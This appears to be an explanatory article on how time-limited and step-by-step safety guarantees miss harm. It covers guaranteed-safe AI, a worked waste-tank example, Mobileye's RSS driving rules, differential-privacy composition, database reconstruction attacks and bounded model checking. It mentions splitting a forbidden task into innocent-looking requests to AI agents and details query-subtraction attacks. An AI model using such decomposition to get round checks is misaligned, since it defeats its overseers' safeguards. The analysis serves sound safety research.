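# Harm that escapes time-limited and step-by-step safety guarantees

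## What a safety guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A safety guarantee is a claim, backed by a proof or a calculated probability, that a system will stay within stated limits. Regulators have long demanded strong evidence of this kind for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and some AI researchers now want the same for AI systems. Many guarantees cover only a fixed period, and many others apply to each of a system's actions separately. Harm can still occur when such a guarantee holds, either after the covered period or through the combined effect of actions that each stayed within their limit.

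### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest proposal for guaranteeing AI safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone cannot guarantee safety, since testers can miss serious failures. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

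Guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* certifies that the system meets the specification in the world model, with either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The 2024 definition adds a condition on each part. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the verifier's guarantee must be quantitative. The world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, overestimating them where feasible.

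A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, and an *action* is something the system does that may change it. A *policy* is the system's way of choosing actions. In the paper's formal version, it takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for the next action. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a check covers. The specification scores each pair of policy and world model between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

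The framework does not fix a time horizon, so whoever writes the specification decides whether it covers the next month or all of time. The requirement to model all future effects does not change this, because it covers only effects *relevant to the specification*. Read literally, it excludes an accident on day 34 if the specification covers 30 days. One could reasonably argue that such a specification fails the first condition, since no society deliberating about acceptable risk would ask for safety only until the end of the month, but that is a judgment about the specification, which the verifier takes as given.

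People working on the framework have planned for limited horizons. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), included the goal of training AI policies with "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees", along with a backup policy to take over whenever verification of the main one failed. ARIA later cancelled the strand of work that contained this goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that mainstream AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. In May 2026, Ammann reported in version 2.0 of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had gone to verification tools instead. Specifications there are claims in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what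 happens over time. Such a language can express "within 30 days" as well as "never", so whoever writes the specification still has to choose the time horizon.

### Three claims that sound alike

Let $s_t$ be the state after step $t$ and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. Let $B$ be the set of bad states, $P$ the set of actions that a rule permits, and $H$ the horizon. Someone who calls a system safe may mean any of these:

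- No bad state within $H$ steps: $s_t \notin B$ for every $t \le H$.
- No bad state ever: $s_t \notin B$ for every $t \ge 0$.
- Every step satisfies a rule: $a_t \in P$ for every $t$.

"No bad state ever" is the standard example of what computer scientists call a safety property. *Model-Checking Linear-Time Properties of Quantum Systems* (2011) gives the usual slogan, "something bad never happens", and the formal idea that every violation starts with a bad prefix, a finite stretch that no continuation can undo. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) likewise requires that an observer can detect the bad thing in finite time and that nothing later can remedy it. So if a system ever violates such a property, some finite horizon is long enough to expose the violation. But that horizon may not be known in advance, and no single horizon works for every system.

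A system that is safe for all time is also safe up to every time limit $H$. Complying with its rule at each step doesn't guarantee either kind of safety without a further argument, typically an inductive invariant (a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves). A system can also be safe without complying at every step, since it can break its rule once, stop, and never reach a bad state.

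### The waste tank

A controller pumps liquid waste into a tank that holds 100 units, starts empty and never drains. A rule limits it to 5 units a day, and it adds 3. The state is the level in the tank, the action is the amount added that day, and a bad state is any level above 100. After $t$ days the level is $3t$.

The controller adds 3 units to the tank each day, which the rule allows. An engineer who runs a 30-day check finds 90 units at the end and passes the system. The tank holds 99 units on day 33 and overflows on day 34, when the controller adds 3 more. The certified claims were true, since each day complied with the rule and the tank did not overflow within 30 days. Nobody had checked the claim that the tank would never overflow, which was false from the first day.

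The 30-day result also depends on this controller adding 3 units a day, not on the daily rule. A controller that added the full 5 units allowed would fill the tank on day 20 and overflow it on day 21. The daily limit would have to drop to $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ units for the rule alone to guarantee 30 days without an overflow. No positive limit prevents an overflow forever if the controller keeps adding the maximum. Even at a tenth of a unit a day, the tank overflows on day 1,001.

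Two things have gone wrong here, and either can occur without the other. *Deferred harm* is caused by actions inside the horizon but occurs after the horizon ends. *Accumulated harm* results from a sequence of actions that each satisfy the per-step rule. The controller that adds 5 units a day causes accumulated harm that isn't deferred, because the overflow happens on day 21 and the 30-day check catches it. If the controller instead adds a single 3-unit batch of acid on day 2 and nothing afterward, and the acid eats through the wall on day 40, the harm is deferred but not accumulated, because one permitted action caused all of it.

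| Case | Daily limit of 5 units | 30-day check | 40-day check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a day, overflow on day 21 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| One batch of acid on day 2, leak on day 40 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 3 units a day, overflow on day 34 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The 40-day check does well only because of which cases are in the table. At 2 units a day, the tank overflows on day 51, and the 40-day check passes that case too.

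The original example combines the two kinds of harm. By day 34 the controller has pumped 102 units, 90 of them during the month that the engineer checked. That month's pumping was necessary for the tank to overflow on day 34. Unlike the acid, however, it was not sufficient by itself, because the tank would have stayed at 90 units if the controller had stopped on day 30.

This difference determines how well one of the safeguards suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues would work. They propose deploying an AI system for a limited period, then either verifying it again or shutting it down (or moving it to a safe mode). This works for the waste if the second 30-day check starts from the true level of 90 units. The controller then fails the check, the operators switch it off, and nothing spills. If the engineer instead assumes the tank is empty at the start of each month's check, the controller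 passes every month, including the one in which the tank overflows. With the acid, switching the controller off on day 30 doesn't prevent the harm, which is already on its way.

### True but too narrow

Two better-known failures can look like this one from outside. In the first, the world model is wrong. Suppose the tank holds 80 units but the model has it at 100. The proof that the tank won't overflow within 30 days is valid for the model, but the actual tank overflows on day 27.

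*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this point against the whole framework, arguing that if the set of models an AI system can consider leaves out the truth, a policy may pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. The warning is sound, but the paper goes too far in claiming that the framework has no mechanism for such limits. Dalrymple and colleagues let a world model return a set of probability distributions when nobody knows the right one, and they recommend watching the deployed system for signs that its model is inaccurate. Part of the objection still stands, because a set of distributions helps only if it contains something close enough to the truth. Errors can also enter elsewhere. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, traces them through observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and later updates, and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish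 safety.

The second familiar failure is a wrong definition of harm. For example, the specification might count only spills as harm, while the waste gives off poisonous fumes once the level passes 60 units. Workers would then fall ill from day 21, even though the model predicted the level correctly and the tank did not spill. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger at length. Specifications often rely on *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for harm, and a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

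On day 34 of the original example, neither mistake has occurred. The capacity in the model is right, and overflow is the harm named in the specification. The 30-day limit can fairly be called a bad specification, since a horizon is part of a specification. But a specification includes both what counts as bad and how long to look for it, and someone can get the first right and the second wrong. A better survey of the tank or a longer discussion of what harm means would not have helped, because the engineer already had all the facts needed to predict the overflow but stopped the calculation at day 30.

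### Why guarantees stop at a horizon

Given this, a horizon can look like negligence. Usually it is there because going further costs too much or means relying on guesses.

The most obvious constraint is computation, because an exhaustive check has to follow every possible sequence of events, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for AI agents built on language models, puts the number of options at each step at about 100,000, the size of a model's vocabulary. Ten such choices in a row make $10^{50}$ sequences. Software repair tasks take more than 100 actions and automated research tasks more than 500, which the survey considers too many for exhaustive model checking. One way to limit the computation is bounded model checking, which searches for violations only up to a fixed number of steps.

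Machines that plan while they move have even less time to compute. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that such planners typically look ahead over a much shorter period than the whole task takes, and that a plan that is acceptable during that period may lead to a violation afterward.

Predictions also become less certain the further ahead they extend. The filter in *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto et al., 2026) checks a robot's possible manoeuvres over a period $T$ before letting a command through. The robot discovers obstacles as it moves, so a region that looks clear now may not be clear after the next sensor reading. A permanent guarantee would need strong assumptions about what the robot has yet to see, so the paper limits its guarantee to $T$ and acknowledges that a finite check alone does not establish safety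 for all future time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also points out that when predictions come from a learned model, small errors about friction or delay can add up over a long plan until a trajectory that looks safe in simulation fails physically.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets an $n$-step specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 97% for 30 steps, 69% for 365 and 37% for 1,000. The system may be much safer than these bounds, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

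Other bounds become too loose to rule anything out after enough steps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the chance of any violation up to time $T$ by adding the risks of successive windows, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of windows. If each window covers 10 steps and carries a 2% risk, the bound reaches 100% at 500 steps.

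Under some conditions, the system itself, and not only the proof, also gets worse with time. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) assumes that every safety-critical opportunity carries at least some fixed probability $\epsilon$ of a violation. The chance of getting through $n$ of them without a violation is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so if the opportunities never stop, a violation is practically certain. This conclusion does not apply to an agent whose risk falls fast enough or one that runs out of dangerous opportunities.

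Test data also support only limited guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. One may infer that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. That inference is uncertain, because a car that fails on average once per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. The inference also holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the earlier test is weak evidence of how often the car will fail.

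A finite horizon can still be enough when a task ends. For example, no proof of safe flight is needed for the time after a drone has landed and switched off. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) treats staying safe over a fixed period as the central question for time-critical work. In other systems, the risk of a violation falls over time. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) first proves that the probability of a violation after a certain time is negligible, then runs a finite check up to that time, so the two results together cover the whole future. The controller that adds 3 units a day has no such cut-off, because all the waste it adds stays in the tank.

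## When safe steps add up to a safe whole

A lower daily limit would only delay the overflow of the waste tank. But limits on single steps can guarantee safety forever in some systems and give no protection in others, however strict they are, depending on how the steps combine. Each permitted step may preserve safety, each may add a little harm to a growing total, or steps that are harmless on their own may cause harm together.

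### Steps that preserve safety

The usual way to prove that a system stays safe forever is to find an inductive invariant, which can be written as a set of states $I$. In the definition given in the University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, $I$ must contain every initial state, and every step from a state in $I$ must lead to another state in $I$. For a proof of safety, $I$ must also contain no bad states:

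- $s_0 \in I$.
- If $s_t \in I$ and the rule permits $a_t$, then $s_{t+1} \in I$.
- $I$ and $B$ have no state in common.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in $I$, and each step from $I$ stays in $I$, so the system is in $I$ after every step. Since $I$ contains no bad state, the system never reaches one. An engineer has to check only what a single step can do, but the guarantee holds for any number of steps.

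For the waste tank, let $I$ be all levels from 0 to 100. The original rule fails the check because at level 97 it permits 5 more units, which would bring the level to 102. Suppose the rule instead permits at most $\min(5,\ 100 - \text{level})$ units. From any level $x$ in $I$, the next level is at most $x + (100 - x) = 100$, so the tank never overflows. If the controller adds 3 units a day, the tank reaches 99 on day 33. The controller may then add 1 unit on day 34 and nothing after that, so the plant still has to find somewhere else for its waste.

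The new rule works because it compares each addition with the current level, which reflects everything pumped so far. Tightening the rule, for example by replacing the 5 with a 2, keeps it safe because the tighter rule permits only additions that were already permitted. This holds only as long as the system always has a permitted action left. The tank controller can always add nothing, but a car at speed has no equivalent option.

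Finding the right set $I$ is often hard. "The two cars are not touching" is not inductive, because it is true of cars one metre apart at motorway speed and may be false a moment later. The remedy is a stronger condition that each step preserves. Describing exactly which states the system can reach is often very difficult, but UT Austin's *Lecture 3* explains that a simpler invariant that includes some unreachable states is good enough if it implies the property one cares about.

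### A driving rule designed for induction

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-systems company Mobileye, applied this idea to traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worried that a seemingly innocent manoeuvre could lead to an accident much later, which would make a car's decisions very hard to verify, so they designed the rules to "follow the inductive principle". They aimed for a car that never causes an accident, but did not promise that it would never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

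The simplest rule concerns a car following another in a single lane. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}.$$

The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ until it responds and then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and the three rates are 0.3, 0.6 and 1 times the acceleration of gravity. The rear car covers 12.9 metres before braking and 59.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 31.9 metres.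 The safe distance is therefore 40.5 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make what the paper calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{accel}}$ during the response time, and must then brake at the required rate until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must wait for a safe gap before driving off. The formula sets the safe distance just large enough for this response to avoid a collision. Afterward the car is again at a safe distance or standing still, so the same argument applies to every later dangerous moment.

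On a road with many cars, each car works out its response to every other car separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. This works because the basic rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to accelerate when another car approached fast from behind, a driver behind a braking car would have to speed up and slow down at once. Conflicts can still arise at junctions and merging lanes, and the model handles them with right-of-way rules. There are no collisions if everyone behaves as the model assumes and responds properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions and continuous movement, to confirm this result for motion along the lane.

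The proof depends on its assumptions and no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, for example because it hits a boulder. A higher assumed value covers more cases but requires the rear car to keep a longer distance. At the extreme, the rear car must allow for any car ahead stopping instantly, which increases the required distance from 40.5 metres to 72.4. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values. The proof also needs other road users to cooperate, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) emphasises.

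The most detailed critique came from a project that Intel itself funded. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose both cars brake at the same instant, the rear one from 30 m/s at 9 m/s² and the front one from 20 m/s at 4 m/s². Each needs 50 metres to stop, so the formula requires no gap. After two seconds, however, the rear car has travelled 42 metres and the front car 32, so they have collided unless they started more than 10 metres apart. The original proof still holds because it assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one, but that assumption fails for a sports car behind a loaded lorry. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

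Koopman and colleagues had more trouble with physical conditions than with the algebra. Friction, slopes, bends and worn brakes all change how fast a car can stop, and these conditions may change while it is braking. At 25 metres per second, the safe distances they calculated run from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, the latter for a car on ice behind one that can stop dead. Keeping the larger distance on a dry summer road would be impractical, so they proposed dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges and proving the rule separately for each. Those proofs don't establish that the car has correctly recognised the conditions it is in. A stricter limit on actions can also make a system less safe by ruling out the action it needs. Koopman and colleagues warned that capping how hard cars may brake would make $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ easier to know, but that a cap set too low would lengthen stopping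 distances and cause other crashes.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the RSS rules were written as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. The KeYmaera X proof has since answered part of this objection.

Standards bodies have focused more on the assumptions than on the formula. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned to use RSS as the starting point for a standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Jack Weast, who co-wrote the 2019 critique, led the working group. The published standard, IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022), sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users may behave. The working group excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety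 of the whole system. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation relies on a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the UN's draft technical regulation, found that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and required no particular technology, which would leave RSS optional.

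### Harms that add up

With the original tank rule, no single addition is dangerous and all of them count toward the overflow. Privacy researchers have worked out the mathematics of a similar problem very precisely. Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about its patients and adds random noise to each answer. Differential privacy limits how much the answers can depend on any one patient. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible answers,

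$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ measures the privacy loss, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. Someone who is 50% confident that a patient has a disease can become at most 52.5% confident after one answer.

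A database usually has to answer many questions. By the basic composition theorem, given in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), $k$ answers that are each $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private are together $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$-private. A hundred answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ have a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. The factor grows from $e^{0.1}$, about 1.105, to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

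This bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer leaks as much as possible in the same direction. With fresh noise each time, some answers mislead the observer and partly cancel the others. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this. In the version in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), for any chosen $\delta' > 0$ the total is

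$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1),$$

with an overall allowance of $k\delta + \delta'$. For 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with $\delta = 0$ and $\delta' = 0.00001$, the first term is 4.80 and the second 1.05, for a total of about 5.85. The factor falls from 22,000 to about 350, which is still enough to take an observer from even odds to 99.7%. With fewer than 29 questions, the basic bound is actually the lower of the two. With 10,000 questions the advanced total is about 153, most of it from the second term, which grows in proportion to $k$.

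*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, tightened the bound further, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes later improvements for procedures that satisfy additional constraints. Tighter bounds make the accounting more accurate, but they cannot stop the losses from adding up. Suppose the hospital answers "does this patient have the disease?" truthfully 52.5% of the time and falsely otherwise, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. One answer reveals very little about the patient. But the majority of 101 independent answers is right about 69% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 is wrong less than once in a million.

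A stricter limit per answer delays this result. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each answer is true 50.25% of the time, and an attacker needs about a million answers instead of ten thousand to be equally sure. That delay may be enough if the database closes first. If it stays open, the hospital needs to stop answering when the running total reaches a set limit.

### Reconstructing a database from its statistics

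In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed that such severe leakage extends beyond artificial examples to any system that answers too many questions too accurately, whatever kind of noise it uses. For example, a database might hold one secret bit for each of $n$ people, 1 for those who have a disease and 0 for the rest. The attacker asks how many people in various groups have a 1, and each answer is off by at most $\alpha n$.

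If the attacker asks about all $2^n$ possible groups, he can recover all but at most $4\alpha n$ of the secrets. With errors of up to 5% of the population, that is at least 80% of them. He picks any list of bits whose count for every group is within $\alpha n$ of the published answer. Suppose his list were wrong about more than $4\alpha n$ people. Then it would contain either more than $2\alpha n$ false zeros or more than $2\alpha n$ false ones. He asked about exactly that group of people, and its true count would differ from the count in his list by more than $2\alpha n$. But both counts are within $\alpha n$ of the published answer, so they can differ by at most $2\alpha n$.

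Nobody can ask $2^n$ questions about a large population, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. The number of random questions it needs is only proportional to $n$, and it recovers nearly all the secrets if the errors are well below $\sqrt{n}$. For a million people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, or 0.1% of the population. The attacker never asks about anyone by name. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020), by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, presents a version in which he knows everything about each person except the secret and uses those facts to define the groups he asks about.

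Such attacks have worked outside theory. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory requires. The US Census Bureau carried out a much larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. However, some families of questions, such as histograms, allow private answers with errors well below $\sqrt{n}$. Preventing reconstruction also does not guarantee privacy. A hospital could compute its statistics from a random half of its patients, which would keep an attacker from learning three quarters of the secrets but might expose everyone in the chosen half.

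### Harm that comes from a combination

Composition theorems assume that each answer uses fresh, independent noise. Without that assumption, answers that are perfectly private on their own can reveal private information when combined. Suppose a hospital codes a patient as 1 if ill and 0 if healthy. It flips a coin and publishes the result as 1 or 0. Later it publishes a second number, which is 1 if that same coin result differs from the patient's code and 0 if they match. Each number alone is a fair coin flip that reveals nothing about the patient, so each satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$. Together they reveal the code with certainty. The limit on each release cannot be tightened to prevent this, because it is already zero.

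Keepers of classified databases call a related difficulty the aggregation problem. They label each item according to the damage its disclosure would do, but a collection of unclassified items can still be secret. *NCSC Technical Report 005*, by Ashby, Jajodia and Smith, addressed the problem for US designers and evaluators of secure databases. The US Department of Defense's *Inference and Cover Stories* gives the example of a flight listed as carrying medical supplies to Europe, but which a user without clearance can work out is a reconnaissance flight.

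Giving every item a score and limiting each user's total works for privacy losses, but it cannot handle this problem in general. Suppose there are two flights, and that the cargo and destination of the same flight together reveal its mission, while two cargo lists or two destinations reveal nothing. Let the cargo scores be $c_1$ and $c_2$, the destination scores $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the limit $L$. To block both revealing pairs, $c_1 + d_1$ and $c_2 + d_2$ must each exceed $L$, so the four scores must add up to more than $2L$. To allow both harmless pairs, $c_1 + c_2$ and $d_1 + d_2$ must each be at most $L$, so the same four scores must add up to at most $2L$, which contradicts the first requirement.

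The database could withhold every destination. This rule about single items works, but it denies users a lot of harmless information. A milder restriction may achieve nothing. Suppose a firm has 50 employees and its salary database gives exact totals, but only for groups of 10 to 40 people. Anyone can work out the director's salary by asking for the total pay of 20 engineers, then for the total of the same 20 plus the director, and subtracting. Narrowing the range to groups of 20 to 30 blocks neither query. An attacker can often turn one forbidden query into several allowed ones, according to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo. People do much the same when they split a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests to AI agents.

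Protection therefore has to apply to combinations. In *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987) proposed attaching security labels to views, which are definitions of arbitrary sets of stored or derived data. A view can cover both the cargo and the destination of a flight, so an administrator can classify the pair and leave each item unclassified. But someone first has to realise that the pair is dangerous. Thirty items form 435 pairs and more than a billion possible sets, and a reader may complete a dangerous combination with a fact that was never in the database.

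## Checking a fixed number of steps versus proving safety for all time

An inductive invariant proves that a system stays safe forever, but someone has to find one first. Bounded model checking doesn't need an invariant and searches for violations up to a fixed number of steps. Its result doesn't cover later steps unless the engineer can show that they would add no new states. Some methods extend these searches into proofs that cover all time.

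### How a bounded check works

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, survey the method, which Biere and others had proposed in 1999. It turns a question about behaviour over time into a single logical formula. Let $I(s)$ be true if the system can start in state $s$, $T(s, s')$ if it can move from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, and $p(s)$ if $s$ is safe. For a bound of $k$ steps, the formula is

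$$I(s_0)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1})\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg p(s_i).$$

The first part requires $s_0$ to be an initial state. The second part contains $k$ copies of the step rule $T$, one for each step. Engineers call this copying "unrolling the transition relation". The third part, the negated safety property, is true if at least one of the $k+1$ states is unsafe. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any it finds form a counterexample, a step-by-step route to an unsafe state. If there are none, no violation is possible within $k$ steps.

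Biere and colleagues give the example of two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Each process has a bit that is 1 while it uses the resource, so the bad state is 11. The system starts at 00. Suppose a programming error allows a step from 10 to 11. With $k = 2$, the solver returns the states 00, 10, 11, in which one process takes the resource and the other then takes it too.

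For the original waste tank, $s_0 = 0$, each step sets $s_{i+1} = s_i + 3$, and a state is bad if $s_i > 100$. The formula has no solution for $k = 30$ or any other $k$ up to 33. For $k = 34$, the solver returns the sequence from 0 to 102, which shows the engineer the day of the overflow.

A spreadsheet would work just as well here, because this controller can act in only one way each day. The solver is more useful when there are many possible sequences. Suppose the controller may add any whole number of units from 0 to 5 each day. Over 21 days, that allows about 22 quadrillion sequences, of which only 12,650 overflow the tank. The solver can search these without checking each one. It tries some values, works out what follows, and when it reaches a contradiction, records the cause so that it can skip other sequences that would lead to the same contradiction. For example, a tank that holds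 95 units or less on day 20 cannot overflow on day 21, which eliminates an enormous number of sequences.

The formula grows in proportion to $k$, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially. In 2003, Biere and colleagues put the usual limit for hardware designs at about 80 steps, although engineers at the computer maker Compaq had reached 144 with one of their processors.

### When a finite number of steps is enough

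Suppose the controller adds 3 units when the level is at most 97 and otherwise empties the tank. Starting from empty, the level rises by 3 each step until it reaches 99, then returns to 0. This cycle has 34 levels, and the tank reaches the last one after 33 steps. A 33-step check therefore examines every level the tank will ever reach, and passing it proves that the tank never overflows. A 30-step check would miss levels 93, 96 and 99.

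In this example, 33 is a *completeness threshold*, which means that finding no violation within 33 steps proves that none ever occurs. Every system with finitely many states has such a threshold. To prove that no bad state ever occurs, it is enough to check as many steps as it takes to reach the farthest reachable state by its shortest route. No such number exists for the original tank, because its level in the model rises forever.

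As Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, the smallest threshold is 0 if the system is safe, because a safe system passes a check of any length. Otherwise it is the length of the shortest route to a violation. Computing it is therefore at least as hard as finding out whether the system is safe, which was the original question. Engineers have to use a larger number that they can compute without knowing whether the system is safe.

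Even the number of steps needed to reach every state is difficult to compute. The solver would have to show that for *every* state reachable in $i+1$ steps there *exists* a route of at most $i$ steps, and ordinary SAT solvers handle only questions about what exists. It is easier to find the length of the longest path from an initial state that never visits the same state twice. This length is never too small, because a shortest route never repeats a state, but it can be much too large. For example, if a display can jump from any of 1,000 numbers to any other, one step is enough to reach every number, but a path without repeats can go on for 999 steps.

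Thresholds also grow very quickly with the size of the system. A 32-bit counter uses only 32 bits of memory but takes more than four billion steps to go through all its values. A counter can raise the threshold even if it has no effect on safety. Suppose the computer that runs the draining tank also keeps a 16-bit count of days, which returns to zero after 65,536 days and has no effect on the pump. A state now includes both the level and the day count, and this combination repeats only after 1,114,112 days. The number of steps needed to reach every state rises from 33 to 1,114,111.

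An engineer who notices that the pump ignores the day count can leave it out of the model. Biere and colleagues describe research that found better thresholds by analysing the structure of circuits, and many of the circuits had thresholds as small as 20. In the worst case, however, the threshold grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the time needed to solve a formula that long can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues acknowledge in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that older methods of model checking avoid this second exponential growth. They still defend bounded checks because people mostly use them to find bugs, and a short formula is enough to find a bug that appears after a few steps.

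### Induction over several steps

For the draining tank, ordinary induction is much easier than checking all 34 levels. From any level up to 97, adding 3 units gives at most 100, and from any higher level the tank empties. "The level is at most 100" is therefore an inductive invariant, and the proof does not depend on the number of days.

Some safe systems fail this kind of test. For example, a machine has four states, A, B, C and D, and only D is bad. It starts in A and alternates between A and B forever. C leads to D, but no state leads to C, so the machine never reaches either one. An induction proof of "the machine is not in D" still fails, because it has to check the next step from every state other than D, including C.

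In *k-induction*, the engineer assumes that the last $k$ states were all safe, where ordinary induction assumes this only of the current one. The proof has two parts. A bounded check first confirms that the first $k$ states of every run are safe. The solver then has to show that $k$ safe states in a row never lead to a bad one, which means that this formula must have no solution:

$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl(p(s_i) \wedge T(s_i, s_{i+1})\bigr)\ \wedge\ \neg p(s_k).$$

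With $k = 1$ this is ordinary induction, and the solver finds the solution C, D. With $k = 2$, a solution would need a safe state that leads to C, and none exists. The first two states, A and B, are both safe, so 2-induction proves that the machine never reaches D. If the only way to D were through a chain of ten unreachable states, the proof would need 11-induction.

Increasing $k$ does not always help. If C can also lead back to itself, the proof fails for every $k$, because a sequence can repeat C any number of times before ending in D. Biere and colleagues describe a solution from Sheeran and others, which considers only sequences in which no state appears twice. The proof remains valid because a system that can reach a bad state can do so without repeating a state. With this restriction, $k$-induction eventually proves or disproves safety for every finite system. Comparing every pair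 of states in the sequence adds a number of conditions proportional to $k^2$, but Clarke and colleagues found a way to express the restriction that grows only about as fast as $k\log k$. They also warned that in the worst case $k$ may have to be as large as the completeness threshold, in which case induction saves no work.

### Finding an invariant automatically

Someone who understood the four-state machine could exclude C. The set containing only A and B is an inductive invariant, so ordinary induction then works. With a large circuit or program, nobody may know which states to exclude. Interpolation and property-directed reachability are two automated methods for finding them.

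Interpolation starts from a bounded check that found no violation. It splits the check's formula into the first step, $I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0, s_1)$, and the rest, which includes the requirement that some later state is bad. The two parts share only the state $s_1$. An *interpolant* is a condition on $s_1$ that follows from the first part and contradicts the second. It therefore holds for every state reachable in one step, and no state that satisfies it can lead to a bad state in the remaining $k-1$ steps. The computer can derive the interpolant from the solver's proof that the formula has no solution.

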